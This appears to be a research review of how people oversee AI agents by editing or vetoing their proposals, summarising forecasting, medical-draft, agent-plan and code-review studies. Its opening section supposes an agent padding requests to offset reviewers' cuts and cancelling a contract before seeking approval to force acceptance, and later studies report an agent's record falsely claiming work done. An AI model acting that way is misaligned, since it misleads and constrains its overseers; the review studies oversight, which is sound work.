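### How well the models fit AI agents

The case for the closed rule depends on the proposer foreseeing edits and withholding information. An AI agent may not do this. Whether it checks the price list depends mostly on its training and instructions, and the company running it pays for the extra computing. An agent that doesn't expect edits has no reason to disguise what it found, so the reviewer can have both its information and the power to amend. That could change if developers train agents on reviewers' edits. If reviewers regularly cut an agent's orders by a quarter, it could learn to ask for a third more,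 even without any intention to deceive, much as people pad requests they expect a manager to trim.

The assumption that preferences are fixed is also doubtful. The proposer in the first example always wants 10, but an agent's aims can shift with the wording of its instructions, so a reviewer can't simply learn its bias and subtract it. Many reviewers also work out what they want partly by reading the proposal, so a request for 8 may make 6 look modest.

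Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer can't affect the default, but agents often can because they act in steps. If a purchasing agent cancels the old supplier's contract before it asks for approval of a new one, rejecting the new contract leaves the workshop with no supplier. In the numerical example, this lowers the default from 0 to −2, so the reviewer will now accept 10. A reviewer with only a veto therefore needs to see the planned cancellation before the agent carries it out. The power to amend helps less here than in the model, since changing the terms of the new contract doesn't bring back the old one.

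Another assumption is that the reviewer can amend competently and without effort. If the agent asks for 8 and the reviewer wants 4, any edit that misses the reviewer's ideal by less than 4 is an improvement. If the agent asks for 5, the edit has to miss by less than 1. The better an agent's proposals are, the more accurate a reviewer must be to improve them. These models also leave out errors that an edit can cause elsewhere, such as the short payment for the 250-unit order, because in all but the most general of them, a decision is a single number that nothing else depends on.

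The closed rule also requires the reviewer to keep a promise not to amend a proposal after seeing it. Gilligan and Krehbiel note that the House makes this promise more believable by giving control of procedure to others, such as the Speaker and the Rules Committee. Software can enforce the promise directly. A company could use per-tool settings like LangChain's to allow edits only where the reviewer is likely to know more than the agent.

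## Experiments on people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts or drafts

Most experiments on letting people edit an algorithm's output use forecasts, because forecasts are numbers and researchers can measure how far someone changed one and whether the change helped. People are much more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they can change them, but on average their changes don't make the forecasts more accurate.

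### The right to change a forecast

Many people stop using an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if they make bigger mistakes themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an algorithm's mistakes if they could change its forecasts.

In the first study, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test (a student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of test-takers). Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, and they knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

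Before they started, most participants had to choose once whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. A second study offered the choice to 816 people online, with tighter limits on changes.

| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
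|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |
| Any change, but only to 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |

A change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5, but letting people make one had almost the same effect as letting them change it by 10. People who chose the model also changed its forecasts by less than they were allowed to. With limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, they made average changes of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3. The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, letting people make small changes raised the share who relied on another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

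This is good news for a company that wants its staff to use a good forecasting model. It is more worrying for oversight of AI agents, where low acceptance is rarely the problem, since Claude Code users already approve nearly all permission prompts. If an edit button works like the 2-percentile limit, it could make reviewers more comfortable with an agent without helping them fix its worst mistakes.

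### What the changes did to accuracy

In both studies, people who could change the model's forecasts were more accurate than people who couldn't because they were more likely to use the model, not because their changes were good.

The third study separated the two effects by assigning 818 people to a method for their first 10 forecasts. Those who could change the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than those who had to use them unchanged. Those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles fell in between, and their errors didn't differ significantly from either group's. Participants then learned how they had done and chose a method for 10 more forecasts.

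| Method chosen for the second round | Average change to the model's forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with changes up to 10 percentiles | 5.0 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 0 | 18.2 |
| Model, with any changes | 7.7 | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | not applicable | 24.5 |

The gap between 17.9 and 18.2 is small enough to be chance. People also picked their own methods in this round, so the more careful ones may have picked different methods from the others. Still, as in the first round, limited changes did no measurable harm and free changes made the forecasts worse.

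Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often worsened the model's forecasts. They argue that this may be acceptable, because people who reject the model do even worse. That argument holds when the alternative is the person's own, less accurate forecast. It is weaker for an AI agent's proposed actions, because rejecting one usually just causes a delay, which may be better than a bad edit.

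The participants also had no information that the model lacked. Large changes may help when the forecaster does have such information, for example when a company planner knows about a coming promotion.

Being able to make changes also seems to have raised people's opinion of the model. Of those who could change its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. Some of this difference may be because those who couldn't make changes had made no forecasts and so hadn't found out how inaccurate their own were.

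### A newer test with bike rentals

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. The average hour had 190 rentals, and the model was off by about 80. One group could only use the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, another could move each one by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change them freely. Again, more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts. Graphs showing how the model reached its forecasts had a smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant.

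Sixty-eight participants beat this model. A few probably got lucky over 20 forecasts, but only one of the 68 beat the model without access to its forecasts.

Both experiments directly compare editing with accept-or-reject, but participants accepted or rejected the model once, for all 20 forecasts, before seeing any of them. A person reviewing an agent sees each proposal and can approve or reject it separately. The results are therefore better evidence of whether people will adopt a tool than of how well they review its output.

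### How far people move towards advice

Partial acceptance has its own measure in research on advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final answer. The weight on advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose a manager thinks a workshop needs 250 parts, the purchasing agent recommends 400, and the manager settles on 310. The weight is (310 − 250) / (400 − 250) = 60/150 = 0.4.

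That result is typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. The true average may be somewhat lower, because studies in which people moved very little seem to be missing from the published literature.

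The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of their errors. If the workshop actually needs 330 parts, the manager's 250 is off by 80 and the agent's 400 is off by 70, but the midpoint of 325 is off by only 5. If both guessed too low, the midpoint would still beat the worse guess. A weight below 0.5 therefore usually means people trust themselves too much, unless they have reason to think the advice is poor.

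People moved 48% of the way toward the advice when they believed the advisor was good, 37% when they had no particular reason to think so and 32% when they believed the advisor was poor. Of the factors Bailey and colleagues tested together, only the advisor's perceived quality independently predicted how far people moved. An agent with an undeserved good reputation could therefore move reviewers a long way in the wrong direction.

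AI advice seems to get about the same weight as other advice. In a forecasting game with 69 players, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found average weights of 0.38 and 0.41 for advice labelled as coming from two AI systems and 0.44 for advice labelled as a human expert's. This ranking isn't reliable, because it changes with the method of calculation. A method that gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the player's first estimate put one AI system at 0.65 and both the other system and the expert at 0.55.

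An average weight on advice of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it and six ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these cases in more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

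*Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* shows mathematically that blending two estimates often beats picking one, even when the person misjudges how much weight each deserves. Editing a numerical forecast therefore has an advantage over approving or vetoing it, because the reviewer can blend the algorithm's estimate with their own. Many of an agent's proposals don't have a midpoint, though. A reviewer can't average two suppliers, and a medical reply halfway between "stomach bug" and "go to hospital" could be dangerous.

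### Starting from someone else's draft

In advice experiments, people give their own estimate before they see the advice, but someone who edits an agent's proposal usually sees the proposal first and may never form an independent view. This makes anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the number or idea one started from, more likely.

In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast before giving their own, and could change it freely, ended up 8.2 percentiles away from it on average. People who made forecasts without seeing the model's ended up 18.7 away. About a third of the second group had already chosen to be paid according to the accuracy of the model's forecasts, so they had little reason to take care with their own, which may have widened the gap. Anchoring helped here because the model was more accurate than the people. If a forecast is badly wrong,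 anchoring keeps the reviewer's answer close to the mistake.

Anchoring can lead someone editing a written draft to fix details and leave the main fault. An editor who reads line by line will notice a clumsy phrase or an abrupt tone. But if the draft rests on a wrong assumption, each sentence may still make sense given the others, and if it leaves out an urgent warning, there is no bad sentence to correct. To find either fault, the editor has to work out what the reply should have said before judging the draft, which is effort the draft was supposed to save them.

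Polished writing may make this worse. In an experiment reported in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts of scientific papers for a hypothetical conference. When they didn't know who had written the abstracts, they changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, often because they found the AI-written ones more readable. When they knew the source, they edited both kinds about equally. Other experts accepted the edited versions of both about equally often, so the AI abstracts may simply have needed less work. But a false statement can be as readable as a true one, so an editor who judges by readability will miss it.

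### Patient messages with planted errors

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-written replies to messages from fictitious patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the replies contained known serious errors. One misspelt a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

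At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, so the repair rate was at most 35% for each of the four drafts. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the error in the draft about the child with ketoacidosis, so its repair rate was at most 25%. One physician caught and corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that was still wrong.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians, at most 9, sent each faulty draft without any edits, but at least 13 missed each error. So for each faulty draft, at least four physicians edited it but left the error in, and for the ketoacidosis reply, at least six did.

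Anchoring on the draft's diagnosis could explain why physicians missed the blood clot and ketoacidosis, but not why most of them also missed the misspelt medication, which was there on the page. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. Afterwards, 90% of them said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The study was small, and a physician may be more careful with a real patient. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. The published figures also don't include a harm rate, which would require knowing whether anyone introduced errors into the 14 sound drafts. The miss rates can't be applied directly to live clinics because clinicians there leave most AI drafts unused, according to the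 studies collected in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

### Accepting or rejecting suggested changes to text

No published experiment seems to have let one group edit AI-written drafts, limited another to accepting or rejecting them, and counted the planted faults that survived in each group's drafts. The closest is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), in which students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. The students could accept or reject each suggestion but not change it. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

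In the main comparison of 129 students, those who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Those who also had to write a reason for each decision accepted 41% of the flawed ones and 86% of the sound ones. The extra step made students more selective, though many of their reasons were superficial. Tao and colleagues don't claim to know why the requirement worked.

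Editing might have a similar effect, since it is hard to rewrite a suggestion without reading it. But a student who could edit might also polish the wording of a paragraph about an invented theory and leave the theory in. Adding a third group that could edit the same eight suggestions would show which happens more often.

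## Experiments on people who edit an agent's plan or actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 participants, 121 of whom could edit an AI agent's plans. On average, the plans came out slightly worse when people could edit them. A few people repaired a faulty plan, but others damaged correct ones.

### Six tasks and four groups

Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms or paying a credit card bill, in a simulation where no real money moved. For each task, the agent wrote a plan and then turned it into actions one step at a time.

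One group of 63 people could neither edit the agent's plans nor correct its actions. Another 64 could correct its actions, 61 could edit its plans, and 60 could do both. No group could simply reject a plan, so the experiment compares editing with no review rather than with a veto.

As in Magentic-UI, people editing a plan could add, delete or rewrite steps, and they could also split a step in two. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also removed the details listed under it, and some participants asked for an undo button.

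People who could correct actions saw each one before it ran. They could approve it, send the agent a comment and have it try again, or choose a different action and fill in the arguments themselves. They made this last kind of edit 445 times and sent comments 254 times.

The software turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, so if a step described two actions, the agent carried out only one. A tutorial explained this before the tasks began.

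### What the edits did to the plans

He and colleagues graded every plan from 1 to 5. A plan got 5 if it covered the whole request with all the necessary details, and 2 if it covered the request but broke the one-action rule. The last column below gives the average grade, first for people who could edit only the plan, then for people who could also correct actions.

| Task | Fault in the agent's plan | Grade before editing | Average grade after editing |
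|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | A last step the agent couldn't carry out | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

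The currency plan improved and the credit card plan didn't clearly change. The other four got worse by a statistically significant amount.

Some faults were hard to see. In the TV task, the user asked for a reservation number, and the plan ended with a step to send it. But the agent had no tool for sending messages, so it submitted the repair request a second time. Participants were supposed to delete this last step even though the user's request seemed to call for it, and they could only have known to do so by comparing the plan with a list of the agent's tools.

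The average of 4.3 probably reflects a few people ruining a sound plan rather than many making it slightly worse. Across all four groups, the three tasks with sound plans started with 744 top-graded plans (248 × 3). After editing, 717 plans had the top grade, including any faulty plans that participants had repaired. About 14 people got the currency task right after editing its plan. If those were the only repairs, participants damaged about 41 of the 363 sound plans they could edit, a harm rate of roughly 11%. Based on the averages, the damaged plans lost about 130 points in total, or about three points each, which is enough to take a plan from 5 to 2.

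Participants appear to have repaired the faulty currency plan about 12% of the time, roughly as often as they broke any given sound plan. The true rate of breaking sound plans may be a little higher, because the analysis excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

### What the edits did to the results

The next table gives the share of tasks that ended with the right result in each group.

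| Task | No control | Could correct actions | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

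The averages don't differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks do. In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan was correct, but people who could edit it got worse results. He and colleagues don't report what these people changed. The plan may have looked wrong to them because its first heading was "Set the alarm for every day", although the details underneath correctly listed Monday to Friday. The evening alarm also looks like a mistake, even though the user had asked for it.

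Correcting actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request and then booked hotels for it. Letting people correct actions probably helped because they could compare a specific itinerary with the request, but it only raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

In the currency task, correcting actions alone didn't help anyone. The agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants could replace an action, but they couldn't add a step to the plan once the agent had started.

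The credit card task shows that the grades can be misleading. According to the task description, the agent had to look up the full card number to complete the task correctly, and the unedited plan left out that step. The agent still got the right result 78% of the time with that plan, so the missing step mattered less than the plan's grade of 3 suggests.

### Effort, confidence and trust

Editing plans made the work feel more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating. Correcting actions also took more effort. The group with no control was the most confident. People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and people who corrected actions were less confident in the agent's execution.

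Lower confidence didn't help people tell good plans from bad ones, though it could have been warranted, since only about half the tasks ended well. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a top-graded plan or distrusted any other. Every group scored 50% or 51%, about what someone would score by trusting every plan, since half the original plans were sound. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 79% to 97% of people trusted each faulty plan.

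One participant, who found the planning stage hard, wrote: "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

### What may have dated

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. Even when a plan had the top grade, the agent got the wrong result about a third of the time, mostly because it filled in the wrong arguments or failed to produce a valid action. A current model would make far fewer of these mistakes. It would probably also carry out both currency transactions, whether or not they were in the same step.

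The format probably also accounts for some of the harm from editing. The damaged plans lost about three points on average, which put them near the grade for breaking the one-action rule. The same people might do less damage to a plan written in ordinary prose, because a good model can follow an untidy one.

A better model won't help if someone types the wrong time into a plan, though, and may carry out the mistake more reliably. People's readiness to trust a plausible plan isn't specific to GPT-3.5 either. Once models write sound plans often enough, the same editing habits will do more harm than good.

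The participants may have been less careful than real users. They earned £8.10 an hour plus 5p for each top-graded plan or correct result, and the bank accounts weren't theirs. Like the people in the forecasting experiments, they had no private knowledge to add, such as which hotels they would hate on a trip of their own.

He and colleagues suggest showing each step of the plan alongside the action the agent expects to take for it. In the currency task, the reviewer would have seen a single purchase beside a step that was also supposed to include a sale. They also suggest letting the agent do a trial run in a simulation, so that people can see the result before deciding whether to step in.

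### Questions that make reviewers examine a plan

An editing tool is of little use to someone who doesn't suspect that anything is wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers would find more faults if they had to answer a question about the plan first. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written in advance for five writing tasks. Two of the plans were sound, and the other three had planted faults: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a rewrite of meeting minutes and irrelevant steps in a news summary. Each draft followed its plan, so any fault in the plan also appeared in the draft.

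One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some people did both, and a control group did neither. Participants wrote feedback for the AI, as they would when returning work for revision, but did not edit anything themselves. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the fault.

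The assumptions group missed the fewest faults and the "what if" group missed the most. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so asking about assumptions may be no better than asking nothing.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts even that. It found that the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the control group. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but the adjusted one ranks the four groups in the opposite order from the simple comparison and reverses the result for tasks with and without faults. Swapping the codes for right and wrong answers in one of the analyses would produce this pattern. Asking about assumptions helped a lot if the swap is in the adjusted analysis, but did harm if it is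 in the simple comparison. Without an explanation for the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

Separate interviews with 12 people give a better idea of how such a question might help an editor. Five concentrated on the draft before the plan, and three used the plan only for reference. The questions made people look at steps they had skipped. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step and realised that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material. A reviewer who finds such an assumption knows what to edit. Neither question is likely to help as much with a missing step, because both ask about steps already in the plan.

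### Errors in a web agent's record of its work

People reviewing a web agent's work often have to rely on a long record of its actions, with text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used Magentic-UI and could edit its plans or take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. To correct the estimate, they also needed to know the real price.

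The agent's record could also be wrong. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The record listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. Four of the 12 participants said that when the agent asked for approval, they wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the action.

In the second study, people used three kinds of summary to judge an agent's answers from finished tasks. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed for each kind of summary. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

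The third study compared an improved checklist, with links to the relevant text and screenshots, with the ordinary record. Twelve new people used both displays to judge answers from an agent running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
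| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist made people faster, and more confident when they were wrong, but the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer mistakes about right answers. These figures are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. People may have been more confident partly because the checklist put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if it hadn't met it.

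Someone who edits from such a checklist will probably concentrate on the unticked items and leave a falsely ticked item alone. The list of assumptions looks more useful. For example, the ticket price depends on whether a family lives in Washington state. If the agent wrongly assumes that they don't, the family can correct it without reading the whole record. Several participants wanted to change the requirements or assumptions and have the agent redo the work. That would also avoid leaving old figures in later steps.

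### Silent faults in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers from their first check to the finished correction. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the agent's functions were correct, two had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent fault that passed the checks. People could edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent for changes. They knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

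Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they corrected the fault in only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-fault tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What happened in the 43 failed reviews | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reviewer ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The reviewer checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
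| The reviewer tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| The reviewer produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The reviewer recognised the fault but didn't correct it | 4 |

In 39 of the 43 failures, the reviewer did not know the code had a fault. People who recognised a fault through a relevant test corrected it in 26 of 30 tasks, either by editing the code themselves or with the agent's help. Better editing tools could therefore have prevented at most four of the failures.

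The billing task shows why general checks weren't enough. The agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from each customer's total but didn't. Rerunning the supplied example, asking the agent to "check" the code, or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should have been zero and wasn't. Participants corrected this fault in nine of 12 tasks. Only one of 12 corrected a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes, a fault that appears only when one class starts exactly when another ends.

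Beginners corrected 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers corrected 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

People also improved during the session, correcting 28% of the silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier code had performed. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the later tasks, but they chose more relevant ones and interpreted the results better.

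A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, people who review a reliable agent would be less alert to most of its faulty proposals, because most will come after a run of sound ones.

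The functions were short and the faults were planted. One participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes seemed low. The results don't include a harm rate for the correct code.

Code is well suited to editing because the reviewer can rerun it after a change. The test that exposes the refund fault also shows whether a correction worked. The people who noticed the estimated aquarium price had no such test for a replacement figure, and the people who edited the alarm plan couldn't test their version before the agent carried it out.

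## Records of code review

Software projects store the versions of a proposed change and reviewers' comments on it, so researchers have an unusually large record of people revising agents' work. In early 2025, developers revised pull requests made with Claude Code about as often as their own, and nearly half of the revised ones needed a bug fix. It is much harder to tell who made each revision, or whether anyone read the code that was merged unchanged.

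### Three ways to change a pull request

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's shared code. The author makes the changes on a branch, a separate line of development, and saves them in steps called commits. The project's maintainers then merge the branch into the main code or close the pull request without merging. On GitHub, which hosts most of the projects discussed here, a reviewer can influence the code in three ways before that decision.

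| What the reviewer does | Who writes the new lines | Who else sees them before the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, and the author revises | The author | The reviewer, if they look again |
| Suggests exact replacement lines | The reviewer | Whoever applies the suggestion |
| Commits to the author's branch | The reviewer | Possibly nobody |

A reviewer who comments on a pull request in effect returns the work for revision, while one who commits to its branch edits the work directly. A suggestion is an edit that waits for someone to accept it. According to GitHub's *Incorporating feedback in your pull request*, anyone with write access to the branch can apply a suggestion, and GitHub lists both the person who suggested the lines and the person who applied them as co-authors. Maintainers can also apply suggestions to an outside contributor's branch if the contributor allows it, so the contributor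 may never look at the new lines.

Before coding agents existed, reviewers used suggestions mostly for refinements. Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, collected 8,672 suggestions from 46 projects and classified 1,775 that came with an explanation. About 49% improved code that already worked, 26% changed documentation, 17% changed style and 8% fixed faults, such as code that wouldn't compile. Maintainers merged 76.2% of pull requests with suggestions and 65.7% of those without, but the ones with suggestions took longer and the code didn't become simpler. The merge rates may differ partly because reviewers take more trouble over pull requests they already expect to merge.

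AI agents now review code too, and the fate of their suggestions shows why it is useful to let someone refuse an edit. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Projects adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions but only 16.6% of agents'. In a sample of 383 unadopted agent suggestions, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code, and for another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem differently. If the agents had committed their changes directly, the faulty ones would have entered the code unless a test or a person caught them.

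### How much of an agent's code changes before the merge

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in roughly its first two months to 567 that the same developers made without it. Only the difference in the first row of the table is statistically significant.

| Measure | Made with Claude Code | Made without it |
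|---|---|---|
| Share that maintainers merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of merged pull requests with a single commit | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median size of later revisions, relative to the first version | 94.3% | 121.1% |

The last row covers only merged pull requests with more than one commit. If the first version changed 100 lines, later commits typically changed another 94. Rewriting a line counts as one deletion and one addition, so those 94 changed lines could mean 47 rewritten ones, which is still a substantial revision.

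Watanabe and colleagues read the later commits in all 214 of the revised Claude Code pull requests. They found bug fixes in 47.7%, documentation changes in 29.0%, restructured code in 27.1% and style changes in 23.4% (one pull request could have several). In one case, the agent's code treated a failed file operation as a warning and carried on, and the revision made the program stop instead. In another, someone had to raise a version number that the agent had overlooked. About 15% of the revised pull requests also gained new features, so some of the added lines were unrelated to faults in the first version.

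These figures don't show how often reviewers edit. Watanabe and colleagues counted a merged pull request as unrevised if it had only one commit, and treated every later commit as a revision, whoever wrote it. By that measure, a pull request that opened with three commits would count as revised before anyone had reviewed it. Claude was also a co-author in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests, and co-authored 298 of the 873 later commits. A reviewer may have asked for those changes, or the developer running Claude Code may have noticed the problem first.

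The single-commit figure has the opposite weakness, because GitHub doesn't record the edits developers make on their own computers. A developer could have rewritten half of Claude's code before opening the pull request, and the result would still look like agent code that needed no changes.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) comes closer to separating people's work from agents' by checking who signed each commit. It found that in 3,940 pull requests from four coding agents, agents wrote an average of 78.8% of the commits, and 54.1% of the pull requests contained only agents' commits. The other 45.9% had at least one commit without an agent's signature, which is probably closer to the share that a person edited, though that person could again be the developer who gave the agent the task. The method also doesn't work when agents don't sign their commits, so the figures leave out OpenAI's Codex.

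Rejections leave even less to learn from. Maintainers closed 92 of the Claude Code pull requests without merging them, and nobody gave a reason for 59 of those. Developers had opened five of the 92 only to run automated checks, so those five weren't failures.

Merge rates also vary too much between agents for one to represent the rest. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python projects. Maintainers merged 90% of those from Codex but only 38% of those from Devin. Developers may give different agents different kinds of work, so these rates don't rank the agents by quality.

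None of these figures shows whether the revisions made the code better. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. The agents may have written good code to begin with, or people may have repaired it well. Finding out would require testing the first and last versions of the same pull requests, including those where a fix created a new bug.

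### How often people take part

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked for recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks).

| Who left a recorded review | Pull requests | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
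| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People therefore left a recorded review on 15.9% of the pull requests. (Duma and colleagues' text puts the mixed group at 40.34% of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, but their counts give 31.1%.)

Some of the other 84% may still have been read. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish this from merging it unread. Either way, someone checking whether a company oversees its agents has no evidence that a person looked at the change.

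The low figure also seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of humans'. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Much of the human review of agents' work therefore consists of sending it back for revision. Comment counts are a poor measure of how thorough that review is, because the category for all other human comments includes both detailed criticism and a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

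Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written pull requests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written ones. The share who would block approval while they still had doubts was 19.4% for human code and 43.9% for AI code.

Nearly equal rates of human participation don't rule out closer scrutiny of agents' code, since a person can take part in the same number of reviews but examine that code more carefully. The survey respondents may also be more careful than average, or may have described their standards rather than what they do when busy.

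When checking complicated logic, respondents more often chose to rewrite part of the code themselves if an AI had written it. This reported method is promising for anyone who edits an agent's work because it gives the reviewer an independent version to compare with the agent's, which should reduce anchoring. However, it takes much more time than reading the code.

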